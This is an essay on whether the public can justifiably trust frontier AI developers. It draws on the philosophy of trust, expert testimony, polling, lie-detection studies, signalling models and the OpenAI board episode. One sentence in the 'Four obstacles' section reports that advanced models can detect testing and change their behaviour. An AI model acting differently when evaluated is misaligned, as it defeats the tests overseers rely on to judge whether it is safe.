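# Whether the public can justifiably trust the people who build powerful AI when it cannot check their sincerity or competence

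## What does it mean to trust people the public cannot check?

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) companies are the handful of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. Their leaders and senior researchers decide what a new model should be able to do, which dangers to test it for, and when it is safe enough to sell. These people are the core of what one can call a digital elite, the small group who own, lead or design the most powerful digital systems. Most people affected by their decisions will never meet them and had no part in choosing them.

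The same leaders have said that the technology could do enormous harm. In May 2023 the heads of all three companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They went on building it, and they ask the public to accept two things that outsiders cannot check directly: that they mean what they say, for instance when they tell a legislature that safety comes first, and that they know what they are doing, and so can foresee how a system might cause harm and prevent it. Sincerity and knowledge are a familiar pairing in the philosophy of testimony. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes them as marks of a speaker's trustworthiness.

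### Trust and reliance

People often rely on things and people they do not trust. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the example of a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. The locals may have no choice but to keep buying there. They no longer trust their fellow shoppers, but they can still rely on those shoppers' fear of the new security guards. On Baier's account, to trust someone is to rely on their good will, which leaves the person who trusts open to betrayal. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one morning, but he would not have betrayed them. Baier says that a person who trusts accepts that the other could turn out hostile or uncaring, but does not expect it.

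The philosopher Katherine Hawley later based trust on commitment rather than good will. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch and whose leftovers you eat. You rely on the colleague, but you have no complaint if one day nothing is left over. If the two of you had agreed to this arrangement, you might fairly feel let down.

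Hawley's version is easier to apply to a company. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an executive wishes them well, but anyone can read a published promise, and breaking it wrongs the people who counted on it. From here on, therefore, reliance means acting on the expectation that someone or something will behave in a certain way, whatever the motive, as when a person uses a chatbot because its maker would lose customers if it worked badly. Trust means relying on someone to do what they are committed to do, which leaves one open to betrayal. A person who stops worrying because an AI company has pledged to hold back dangerous models is trusting that company.

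Baier also held that trust usually involves entrusting someone with something valued and giving them some discretion in looking after it. That discretion has limits, so a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention. This account is hard to apply to the digital elite because it is unclear who entrusted them with what. A subscriber entrusts an AI company with some work and perhaps some secrets. But the company's decisions may also affect people who have never used its products, and nobody entrusted it with their safety.

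Checking up on someone can erode trust in them, even if it seems sensible. If A trusts B to drive straight home but secretly follows B's car, it is hard to say that A still trusts B. Milder precautions seem compatible with trust, such as parents buying extra insurance when they lend a teenager the car. Inspecting an AI company closely may therefore do more to reduce how much the public needs to trust it than to justify that trust.

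### Trustworthiness and justified trust

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make a person worth trusting, namely honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has pressed this distinction since her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, against politicians and executives who speak of "rebuilding trust" as if more trust were always better. She argues that people should trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the untrustworthy. A campaign that raised trust in a dishonest firm, for example, would leave its customers worse off.

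Trust is justified when the truster has good enough grounds for it, whether or not it turns out well. If a patient checks a surgeon's credentials but they are expertly forged, the patient's trust is justified even though the surgeon is untrustworthy. A patient who chooses an excellent surgeon because of a pleasant voice has placed trust well, but only by luck.

According to Baier, reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, "or at least" the absence of good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. The second, weaker standard is adequate for strangers in a library, where the danger is small and people have plenty of experience with strangers. It looks too weak for frontier AI. Commercial rivalry gives some reason to expect indifference to outsiders, and even perfect good will would not show that a developer can control what it builds.

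### Believing without the evidence

A diligent citizen looking for better grounds for trust would face a difficulty that extends beyond companies. John Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* by observing that he believes many things for which he has no evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He also believes that relativity physics is correct, but after a losing struggle with freshman calculus, he doubts that he could ever master the evidence for it.

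Hardwig considers an expert, A, who has evidence for a proposition, and a layperson, B, who has none. B has not done the research and may lack the ability to do it. B may also be unable to judge A's evidence, or even to understand it. Hardwig argues that B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, for example because B knows that A has studied the matter long and systematically. In that case B's belief is rational. If it were not, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would become. Having to believe something because others know it is called epistemic dependence.

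Hardwig does not think laypeople should try to escape their dependence on experts entirely. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. Asking a second expert about the first is often wise, but the layperson then has to rely on the second expert too.

Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how often a certain kind of particle appears. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then went through some 2.5 million pictures to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number, and none of them, being experimentalists, could have made the theoretical revisions that the result might call for. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without possessing the evidence,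 or only the group knows it. In a second paper, in 1991, he extended the point to mathematicians, most of whom cannot personally check some modern proofs. Rolin explains in *Trust in Science* that gathering and analysing evidence often takes too much time or money for any one scientist, so research teams rely on trust.

In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Ben Almassi objects to the claim that the layperson has no evidence at all. He argues that a good reason to think an expert has good reasons is also evidence. That seems right, and it makes the layperson's dependence on the expert a matter of degree, since the expert's word is then as strong as the layperson's grounds for thinking the expert reliable. But those grounds are still about the expert, and the layperson has no independent way to check the facts.

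None of this obliges anyone to defer to the head of an AI company. Hardwig says a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. He adds that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can catch a biased colleague by testing the argument itself. Company leaders plainly have a stake, which is a reason to want more than their word but does not show that what they say is false.

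### Four obstacles to checking

Much of the evidence is secret because developers hold the training data, internal test results and records of what went wrong, and they choose what to publish. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm that documents its model's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors information they can use against it, a risk the firm avoids by saying little. Companies can also cut internal safety work with little outside notice. The paper cites Meta, which disbanded its Responsible AI team, and Microsoft, which eliminated its Ethics & Society division.

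Publication alone would not let most people check the evidence, because interpreting it takes expertise. A company might report how often its model refused dangerous requests, but readers would learn little from that figure unless they could judge whether the test requests resembled those of a determined attacker. Hardwig's argument applies best to this obstacle, because independent experts could read the results and explain to everyone else what they show.

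When a developer promises that its next generation of models will be safe, nobody can inspect those models because they do not exist yet. Tests of current models are evidence about future ones only to the extent that the two are alike, and the developer is trying to make the new ones more capable.

Developers may lack evidence about whether their own systems are safe. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that advanced models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so a good test result may not predict behaviour in use. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has concluded that testing a model's capabilities before release is no longer enough to hold developers to account. Hardwig's defence of deference does not cover cases where nobody has the evidence, because he limits it to propositions for which there is evidence and says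 that a sound chain of authority must end with someone who has it. If nobody at the company knows whether a system is safe, a sincere assurance from its chief executive has no evidence behind it, and neither does the belief of anyone who accepts it. Greater access can reduce secrecy but cannot supply the missing evidence.

Airline passengers also rely on an expert whose decisions few of them could assess. Baier remarks that we put our bodily safety into the hands of pilots "with scarcely any sense of recklessness". The passengers' trust rests on a long public record that other people compiled and examined. An authority has licensed the pilot, many similar aircraft have already flown, and a crash is visible to everyone. In the United States, airlines must also report incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, whereas Papakonstantinou and colleagues found no standard, mandatory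 channel there for reporting AI failures. Passengers who still have doubts can choose not to fly, but it is harder to avoid a technology that reaches people through their employers, banks and governments.

### What surveys of trust can measure

Recent polls suggest that most Americans do not trust the people who build AI, though the polls word their questions differently in ways that matter. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), published on 30 March, asked US adults whether the people or organisations leading AI development "represent your interests". Only 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they did not know enough to say. In April 2025 the figures were 5%, 37% and 54%, so opinion moved from uncertainty towards distrust over the year. The question is close to Baier's notion of good will but does not cover competence.

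In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 59% of the US public and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Experts were nearly as distrustful as the public, which suggests that distrust does not come simply from failing to understand the technology. But "responsibly" could refer to motives, skill or both, and the answers do not separate them. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* (2026) reports that 31% of respondents to the 2026 Bentley University–Gallup survey answered "not at all" when asked, "Do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly?" That question covers any business that uses AI, so it is weaker evidence about the companies that build it.

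International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reported a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four Americans said technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released the same month, found that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

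Attitudes to AI are distinct from attitudes to its makers, and survey results on them depend on which answers respondents can choose. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In Pew's recent survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option.

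Distrust has not stopped people from using the products. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports July polling from battleground congressional districts, where voters disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence on lawmakers. Many Americans still used AI regularly, including for questions about health and household budgets. Their position is much like that of the customers of Baier's shop.

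No poll can settle whether such distrust is deserved. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans on 13 November 2026 how trustworthy they considered the leaders of major AI companies, but the answers measure only how trustworthy those leaders seem to people who face all four obstacles to finding out. The public could trust these leaders too much or too little, and either error would have consequences. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a national US survey from 2023 and found that people with more trust in AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. If that trust is misplaced, it weakens support for rules that might have protected the people who hold it.

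## Does an expert's sincerity make the expert trustworthy?

Knowing that the head of an AI company is honest would not settle whether to trust that person, because honest people are often wrong. Philosophers disagree about how much of trustworthiness is honesty, but honesty alone is not enough on any of the main accounts.

### What trustworthiness consists of

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2002), in *Truth and truthfulness*, names two basic virtues of truth, Accuracy and Sincerity. An accurate person does their best to acquire true beliefs, and a sincere person says what they believe. Williams notes that one can define sincerity without mentioning truth, since it only requires a speaker's words to match their beliefs. If a developer sincerely says that a model is safe, listeners learn what the developer thinks, but they may or may not learn something about the model, depending on how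 the developer formed that belief.

Accuracy requires investigators to resist laziness and wishful thinking and to use methods that actually lead to true beliefs. Inquiry also takes time and effort, so people must decide how much of each a piece of information is worth, and Williams points out that someone they trust may put in that time and effort for them. A developer who spends a week on safety tests that needed three months may report the results sincerely, but the people relying on those results have received less care than they supposed.

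Reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Colin McGinn objected that our only duty is to follow the evidence, since nobody can reasonably criticise a person who weighed all of it and still reached a false belief. That is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't help anyone who acted on the belief. A review of the same book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of someone who shouts that a bear is coming when an enemy in a bear suit approaches. The warning is false, even though the person giving it is sincere and has been as careful as anyone could ask.

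O'Neill (2013), in *What we don't understand about trust*, counts reliability, along with honesty and competence, as part of trustworthiness. She has competent and honest friends whom she would not trust to post a letter, because they are forgetful. Other friends are very confident that they can do certain things but overestimate their competence. A company can fail in the same way as the forgetful friends if it honestly means to run a test before every release and knows how, but skips it when a deadline comes.

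Katherine Hawley, who based trust on commitment, argued in her 2019 book *How To Be Trustworthy* that trustworthy people avoid having unfulfilled commitments. This takes diligence in keeping promises and caution in making them. Someone who sincerely promises something beyond their power therefore fails to be trustworthy, even without lying. Telling people something is also a commitment, since the speaker vouches for its truth, so an expert who does not know whether a system is safe should not say that it is. One awkward consequence is that an AI company could protect its trustworthiness by promising very little.

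The political theorist Russell Hardin gave sincerity the smallest role. According to *Trust in Political Leaders as Trustworthiness* (Dieleman, 2025), Hardin thought that we trust people when we believe it is in their interest to take our interests seriously. A subscriber might trust an AI company in this sense because the company wants the subscription renewed. This is closer to reliance, as described in section one, and it gives no assurance to people who buy nothing from the company. A company may also have an interest in protecting someone but lack the ability to do so.

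### Four kinds of expert

An expert who tells the public that an AI system is safe may or may not believe it, and may or may not be able to judge whether the system is safe.

An expert who is competent but insincere knows about a danger and hides it. McGinn's example is a cigarette company executive who knows how harmful the product is and won't say so. Customers then suffer a harm that somebody could have warned them about. Williams thought that deceiving people also wrongs them because, like other ways of dominating them, it subjects them to the deceiver's will in place of the reality that everyone has to live in. Experts can also deceive people for unselfish reasons. *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (Moore, 2018) cites a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors would choose not to tell patients that they had cancer, partly from an unsubstantiated fear of suicide. The doctors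 had the diagnosis right, but their patients lost the chance to decide how to spend the time they had left. In such cases somebody at least knows the truth, and it may eventually come out through a colleague, a court or a leaked file.

Sincere but incompetent experts are harder to catch than dishonest ones. An investigator who looks for lies will find none, and the experts' conviction may persuade people who would have noticed insincerity. They may even share the risk, which can look like proof of good faith but doesn't show that their judgement is sound. However, they will report a problem if they notice it, and someone with better evidence has a chance of persuading them. How often AI developers have been sincere but incompetent is an empirical question, separate from whether they mean well.

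An expert who is neither sincere nor competent is bluffing. If such an expert says that an AI system is safe, the statement reflects neither the system's safety nor the expert's opinion of it, although it may be true by accident. For example, a developer might wrongly believe that a product is dangerous but call it safe in order to sell it. If this lie were exposed, the public might wrongly conclude that the product is dangerous, when they have learned only that an incompetent developer thought so.

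Sincere and competent experts can still do harm. The evidence may mislead them, or listeners may trust them on subjects outside their field. An engineer who can tell whether a model refuses dangerous requests may know no more than anyone else about how the model will affect employment. Even within their field, experts may accept risks that the public would not. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt argued in 2013 that scientists who trust a colleague's results also rely on that colleague to have the right attitude to the consequences of different mistakes. People who trust a developer's claim that a model is safe rely on the developer in the same way, because "safe" means safe enough for some purpose, and a developer eager to release a product may set a lower standard than the public would.

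### Sincere and biased

In another version of McGinn's example, the cigarette executive sincerely believes that cigarettes are harmless after wishfully ignoring the best evidence. This executive may be as clever and well trained as any critic of the industry. But wanting a particular answer has biased the executive's inquiry and made the executive incompetent on the question that matters most to customers.

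The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that natural selection might favour self-deception. As people get better at spotting liars, a liar who knows the truth risks giving it away through small signs of nervousness, while someone who has come to believe the falsehood shows no such signs. If Trivers was right, sincerity sometimes makes a deception work, and skill at reading faces does not protect listeners from people who have fooled themselves. His evolutionary explanation is hard to test, but even if it is wrong, listeners have reason to be wary as long as people can come to believe claims that benefit them.

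The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argue that such beliefs can be pleasant to hold, or can keep a person working at a difficult project, but that acting on them may lead to harmful mistakes. People protect the beliefs they value by avoiding unwelcome information or explaining it away. If so, self-deception should be worst where the believer gets the benefits and others suffer from the mistakes. AI executives fit this description only in part, because they too would suffer in a global catastrophe. But most of the victims would be other people, and believing that their model is safe immediately brings the executives money, status and an easy conscience. Bénabou has also argued that denial can spread inside an organisation. If some people's refusal to face a problem makes their colleagues' prospects worse, the truth becomes more painful for those colleagues to face.

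Williams thought self-deception should be treated like ordinary fraud, where making potential victims more cautious is at least as important as correcting the swindlers. People usually locate the fault in the self that deceives, and so treat self-deception as a failure of sincerity, but the same person is also the victim. A developer could become more cautious without becoming more sincere, for example by writing down before a test what result would count as failure, or by asking someone with no stake in the launch to read the data.

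### Can a good institution do without sincerity?

If procedures can guard against self-deception, good enough procedures might make the speaker's sincerity unnecessary. In 2018 the philosopher Stephen John argued in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. His main case is climate science, where the speaker is often a body such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rather than a single scientist.

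Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out John's argument before criticising it. A layperson who learns from a scientific institution assumes that it works well enough that its claims are best explained by their having met scientific standards, and that claims which meet those standards deserve acceptance. Neither assumption concerns what the spokesperson privately believes. A scientist can properly announce a consensus on the institution's behalf while dissenting from it, but should not assert a sincere belief that rests on data nobody has reviewed. John also borrows the example of a creationist biology teacher whose students learn the truth about evolution because she teaches it correctly, even though she doesn't believe it.

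John also argues that openness and honesty can do damage. Many people have an idealised picture of science, so a look behind the scenes may destroy trust that scientists deserved. In 2009, climate scientists' emails became public. In one of them, the writer mentioned a "trick" and a wish to "hide the decline". Many readers saw the emails as evidence of sharp practice, but according to Moore they showed nothing very unusual. In another of John's examples, a shepherd sees one wolf and cries that a pack is attacking. The townsfolk correctly conclude that the sheep are in danger, and they act in time. John calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. But he forbids "wishful speaking", which is making poorly established claims for some purpose other than spreading knowledge.

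*Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises public trust and openness about bad news lowers it, so the best way to increase trust at present may be to lie. The paper treats this as a problem and proposes solving it by teaching people that science is fallible. Lying in this way would make scientists less trustworthy even though the public would trust them more.

Figdor has a good answer to the shepherd example, which is that John condemns wishful speaking because it treats an audience's beliefs as mere means, and the shepherd treats the townsfolk's beliefs the same way. Moore objects on more practical grounds that well-leading stops working as soon as the audience learns of it, and that it works only on people who already trust the speaker. But the polls suggest that most Americans do not trust the leaders of AI companies. In *The trust-based communicative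 obligations of expert authorities*, Kelsall also rejects the view that authorities may lie to sustain public trust.

John argues that an audience can learn something true from an insincere speaker, as when students learn about evolution from a teacher who rejects it. Figdor replies that the teacher is insincere in playing the role at all, and that sincerity remains a virtue wherever people can speak without fear of reprisal. That may be so, but the students still learn about evolution. However, the example leaves out that the lesson depends on the sincerity of the biologists whose work made the textbook right, because they had to report their observations honestly to one another and speak up when they disagreed.

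The head of an AI company resembles the teacher only if the company's official view has faced comparable scrutiny. Biologists around the world, many of them rivals, have been testing the theory of evolution for more than 150 years. A company's claim that its own model is safe may have passed a few internal reviews by people who want to launch the model. An executive who privately doubts that claim but repeats it is more like the journalist in another of Figdor's examples, who reports what an authoritarian government supplies. The executive's doubts may be some of the best evidence anyone has about the model's safety, and by being insincere, the executive keeps them from the public.

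Moore thinks John also neglects how laypeople judge experts in practice. They seldom do it alone, and instead take cues from others who have looked more closely. After the climate emails came out, there were eight investigations, including one by a House of Commons committee whose members gave the matter the sustained attention that most citizens could not. On this view, distrust can be useful because it leads people to demand scrutiny and safeguards, which make experts more likely to behave well. This is a better but slower route to trustworthy institutions than well-leading, and it works only if the investigators have access to the facts.

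### What a sincere assurance is worth

A small calculation with invented figures shows how much sincerity and competence each contribute. Suppose that 90% of AI systems of some kind are safe, and that an expert examines each system and privately judges 95% of the safe ones to be safe. Suppose too that the expert wrongly passes 60% of the unsafe ones, and always says what they think. Out of 1,000 systems, 900 are safe and 100 are not. Listeners will hear "safe" 915 times, of which 855 are right and 60 are wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance that a system is safe once the expert has said so is

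(0.9 × 0.95) ÷ (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.855 ÷ 0.915 ≈ 93%.

Listeners were 90% confident before the expert spoke, so a perfectly honest assurance added about three percentage points. The table compares this expert with a more careful one, who passes only 10% of unsafe systems. It then shows both experts with a 20% chance of saying "safe" regardless of what they think.

| Expert | Safe systems called "safe" (of 900) | Unsafe systems called "safe" (of 100) | Chance that a system called "safe" is safe |
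|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, always sincere | 855 | 60 | 93.4% |
| Careful, always sincere | 855 | 10 | 98.8% |
| Careful, 20% chance of "safe" regardless | 864 | 28 | 96.9% |
| Careless, 20% chance of "safe" regardless | 864 | 68 | 92.7% |

Sincerity matters more when the expert is careful. Removing the 20% chance that the expert says "safe" automatically cuts the chance that a system called safe is actually unsafe from 3.1% to 1.2% if the expert is careful, but only from 7.3% to 6.6% if the expert is careless. An assurance is informative only if the expert says "safe" more often of safe systems than of unsafe ones. The difference between those two rates equals the chance that the expert is speaking sincerely, multiplied by the difference between how often the expert privately judges safe systems to be safe and how often they judge unsafe systems to be safe. For the careful expert who sometimes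 says "safe" automatically, it is 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.68. If the expert would call anything safe, or cannot tell safe systems from unsafe ones, the difference is zero and listeners should remain 90% confident that the system is safe, as they were before the assurance.

With these figures, a careful expert who might lie is a better guide than a careless expert who is perfectly honest. Their assurances would be equally reliable only if, about 58% of the time, the careful expert were ready to say "safe" whatever they had found. Other figures would give a different balance, and the calculation leaves out the effect of a lie on the people who hear it. Still, the result is a reason against judging experts mainly by how sincere they seem.

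The calculation gives the same answer for lying and self-deception. If wishful thinking turned one in five of the careful expert's unfavourable judgements into favourable ones, listeners would again end up at about 97%, even though the expert was sincere. The remedies differ, however, because a penalty for lying would not deter someone who believes what they say.

An expert's insincerity affects warnings less than assurances. When the careful expert says "unsafe", the chance that the system is unsafe is about 67%. It stays at 67% if the expert sometimes says "safe" regardless of the evidence, because that habit makes warnings rarer but no less accurate. This assumes that the expert has no reason to exaggerate danger, which is why people argue over the motives behind the warnings that AI leaders gave in September 2026.

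Even the best assurance in the table leaves a 1.2% chance that the system is unsafe. That might be acceptable for a program that corrects spelling, but it would be alarming for one that could cause mass deaths. This expert is already fully honest, so only better judgement can reduce the risk, through stronger tests or a stricter standard for what counts as safe. To do the same calculation for real AI leaders, listeners would also have to estimate how often those leaders pass unsafe systems and how often they would call a system safe regardless of their own judgement, neither of which listeners can observe directly.

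## Can outsiders tell whether an AI leader is sincere?

Voters, investors and journalists often judge a leader's honesty from speeches and interviews. Psychologists have tested this skill many times and found that people have very little of it.

### Faces and voices

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, they heard statements of about 52 seconds from strangers, and half of the statements were lies. Most judges could both see and hear the speaker. On average they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, partly because people tend to believe what they hear.

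The average person has too little skill at detecting lies for it to be useful. Suppose that one in ten of a leader's statements is a lie, and a listener of average ability judges a particular statement to be a lie. The chance that it is one rises only from 10% to 12%. If the listener judges the statement to be true, the chance that it is a lie falls to about 9%.

In 20 comparisons, police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and other supposed experts were no better than ordinary people at judging whether the same statements were honest. People who saw a silent video were right barely more often than a coin toss. Previous exposure to the speaker raised accuracy from 52% to 56%, which might help people who have watched an executive for years. But in experiments that varied preparation, planned lies were harder to detect than unplanned ones, and executives usually prepare for interviews.

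Bond and DePaulo suggest that people expect liars to be anxious and ashamed, but that liars easily justify their lies to themselves. Honest speakers who fear being disbelieved can fit this stereotype better than liars do. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that listeners also strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match). An executive may therefore seem more honest just by sounding knowledgeable about AI.

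Most of the lies in these experiments were trivial, but studies of serious lies, including some told by murderers, gave similar results. A more important limitation is that the judges had to decide on the spot. When people describe how they discovered a lie in ordinary life, they usually say that it took days, weeks or months and involved physical evidence or other people. They seldom say that they could tell from how the liar looked.

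### Executives on earnings calls

Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) ran a larger test on company leaders. In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, they analysed 17,150 transcripts of chief executives and 16,032 of chief financial officers discussing quarterly results with investors between September 2003 and May 2007. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later corrected that quarter's accounts and the correction looked serious. Their strictest definition required the US Securities and Exchange Commission to have charged the company or its executives with fraud or material misstatement, which left 274 deceptive calls by chief executives.

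The researchers counted different kinds of words, used the counts to build a statistical model that gave each call a deception score, and tested the model on other calls. In random pairs of one deceptive and one truthful call, the deceptive call had the higher score 57% to 63% of the time for chief executives and 58% to 67% for financial officers, depending on the definition of deception. Deceptive executives more often used phrases such as "you know" and "everybody knows". Deceptive chief executives also used extremely positive words more often and anxious words less often, contrary to the stereotype of liars.

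A score like this might help an auditor decide which accounts to look at first, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. Under the strictest definition of deception, flagging the highest-scoring 10% of chief executives' calls caught about a quarter of the deceptive ones, but only about 4% of the flagged calls were counted as deceptive. Some of the other flagged calls may also have contained lies, since the method treats undiscovered lies as truthful.

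The method also needs facts to check executives' words against. Larcker and Zakolyukina had the corrected accounts, but no comparable record exists of whether an AI executive really puts safety first. They also assumed that the executives knew the accounts were false, so their results offer little evidence about leaders who have deceived themselves.

### Why words alone say little

Listeners can instead ignore a speaker's manner and ask whether someone in that position would say the same thing even if it were false. Economists study this question with models of cheap talk, meaning statements that anyone can make without effort or penalty, whether true or false. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) gives the example of job applicants who all want the highest wage. If employers paid more to anyone who claimed to have high ability, every applicant would make the claim, and employers would learn nothing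 from it. Likewise, if a company wants to release its model whether or not the model is safe, it would call the model safe in either case, and the public would learn nothing from hearing it.

The interests of AI companies and the public usually overlap, since neither wants a catastrophe. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a speaker can convey to a listener in such cases. As an invented example, suppose a new model needs between 0 and 12 more months of testing, and a regulator thinks every length in that range is equally likely. Only the developer knows the right figure. The regulator wants to require exactly that much testing, while the developer would like one month less. Each dislikes a month too many as much as a month too few.

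The developer cannot credibly report the exact figure. If the regulator took reports at face value, a developer whose model needed six months would say five. A regulator who expected this would add a month to every report, so the developer would subtract another, and the regulator would soon learn nothing from the reports.

A vaguer report can still be honest. Suppose the developer says "short" if the model needs less than eight months and "long" if it needs more. The regulator then requires four months after hearing "short" and ten after hearing "long", the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model needs exactly eight months would like seven, which is equally far from four and ten, so either word suits it. Developers whose models need less time prefer "short" and those whose models need more prefer "long", so all of them tell the truth. With these numbers, developers would not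 all be truthful if the report had more than two options. If the developer wanted three months less than its model needs, instead of one, even the two-word report would no longer be honest.

In Crawford and Sobel's general result, the speaker reveals only a range that contains the truth, and the range can be narrower when the speaker and listener want more similar things. A vague assurance may therefore come from an honest speaker whom nobody would believe if they were more exact.

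The theory leaves out that many people dislike lying even when it carries no penalty, and that some false statements do carry legal penalties. It also gives different results for facts that a company can prove. If companies could publish verified test results and could not lie about them, the company with the best results would publish. Listeners would then think worse of the silent companies, so the next best would publish too, and so on. Silence would therefore suggest bad results. But AI companies also have legal and commercial reasons for silence, and no company can publish a verified measurement of its leader's sincerity.

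### Reputation and costly signals

A good record seems like better evidence of sincerity than words. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models the choice of whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In this model, people become credible by consistently giving accurate information or doing useful things. But a dishonest person also benefits from being trusted, and so has a reason to behave well until they can gain more by betraying that trust.

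For example, suppose being trusted earns a dishonest company $10 billion a year, and the company expects this to continue for ten years. It would not give up that income for a one-time gain of $20 billion, but it might for $200 billion. Until it had such an opportunity, its record could look exactly like an honest company's. Bond and DePaulo describe a similar strategy among individuals, in which crafty liars tell the truth about small things and point out what they could have gained by lying.

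A person's record is most informative when it includes times when they could have gained by cheating. This is a particular problem with AI because companies may not have built the most valuable and dangerous systems yet. A company's years of honest conduct with chatbots would be weak evidence of how it would act with a far more valuable system.

A costly signal is an act that a sincere or able person can manage but an insincere or unable one would find too burdensome. In the standard example, which Sobel's survey attributes to the economist Michael Spence, able workers find education easier, so a degree can show employers that a worker is able even if the course taught nothing useful. A warranty can work the same way, because a company that makes reliable goods expects to pay for fewer repairs.

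Giving up a lot of money is evidence of a leader's sincerity only if an insincere leader would not do the same. Suppose a reputation for sincerity is worth $5 billion to an AI company, and delaying a model for three months would cost $8 billion in sales. A leader who cares only about money would refuse to delay, because the company would lose $3 billion overall. A leader who would also pay $4 billion to avoid the risk of harm would accept the delay, because the total benefit of $9 billion exceeds the cost. The public could therefore learn something about the leader's motives from the delay. If the delay cost only $3 billion, both leaders would accept it and the public would learn nothing.

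Outsiders rarely know any of these figures. A company might delay a model because of a technical problem and present the delay as caution. Even if a delay did prove sincerity, it would not prove that the company used the time well.

### Sam Altman and OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with its members. AI Productivity's *Sam Altman Responds to New Yorker Profile Questioning His Trustworthiness* recounts that pressure from Microsoft and hundreds of employees brought him back within days. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) adds that he then purged the board.

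The directors had much better evidence than the public, because they dealt with Altman directly. Dismissing him endangered the company, and most of them soon lost their seats, which suggests that they believed what they said. But they gave the public no examples, so outsiders had to decide whether to trust the directors before they could decide whether to trust Altman.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, and that his conduct did not require his removal. This did not answer the board's charge that he had been less than candid, since someone can lack candor without having to be dismissed. OpenAI did not publish the underlying evidence, so readers could not use it to judge for themselves.

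More evidence emerged in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Sam Altman in The New Yorker. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that the two reporters had seen undisclosed internal memos, obtained more than 200 pages of documents and interviewed more than 100 people. They described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, were among those who compiled the memos.

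Both men later founded rival companies, which gives them a reason to want people to think badly of Altman. But they made these records while still at OpenAI, so commercial rivalry does not easily explain them, although an internal power struggle might. The number of people who made similar complaints also makes the complaints more credible, though less so if these people formed their opinions by talking to one another. According to a description of the magazine's radio episode, *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, there was no single piece of conclusive evidence, only persistent allegations about his conduct.

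In the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed how Altman sells OpenAI's products to investors, the public, regulators and world leaders. These audiences want different things, so a speaker who wants to please them all may be tempted to tell each something different. Outsiders can compare such statements, which is one of the few tests of candour they can carry out themselves.

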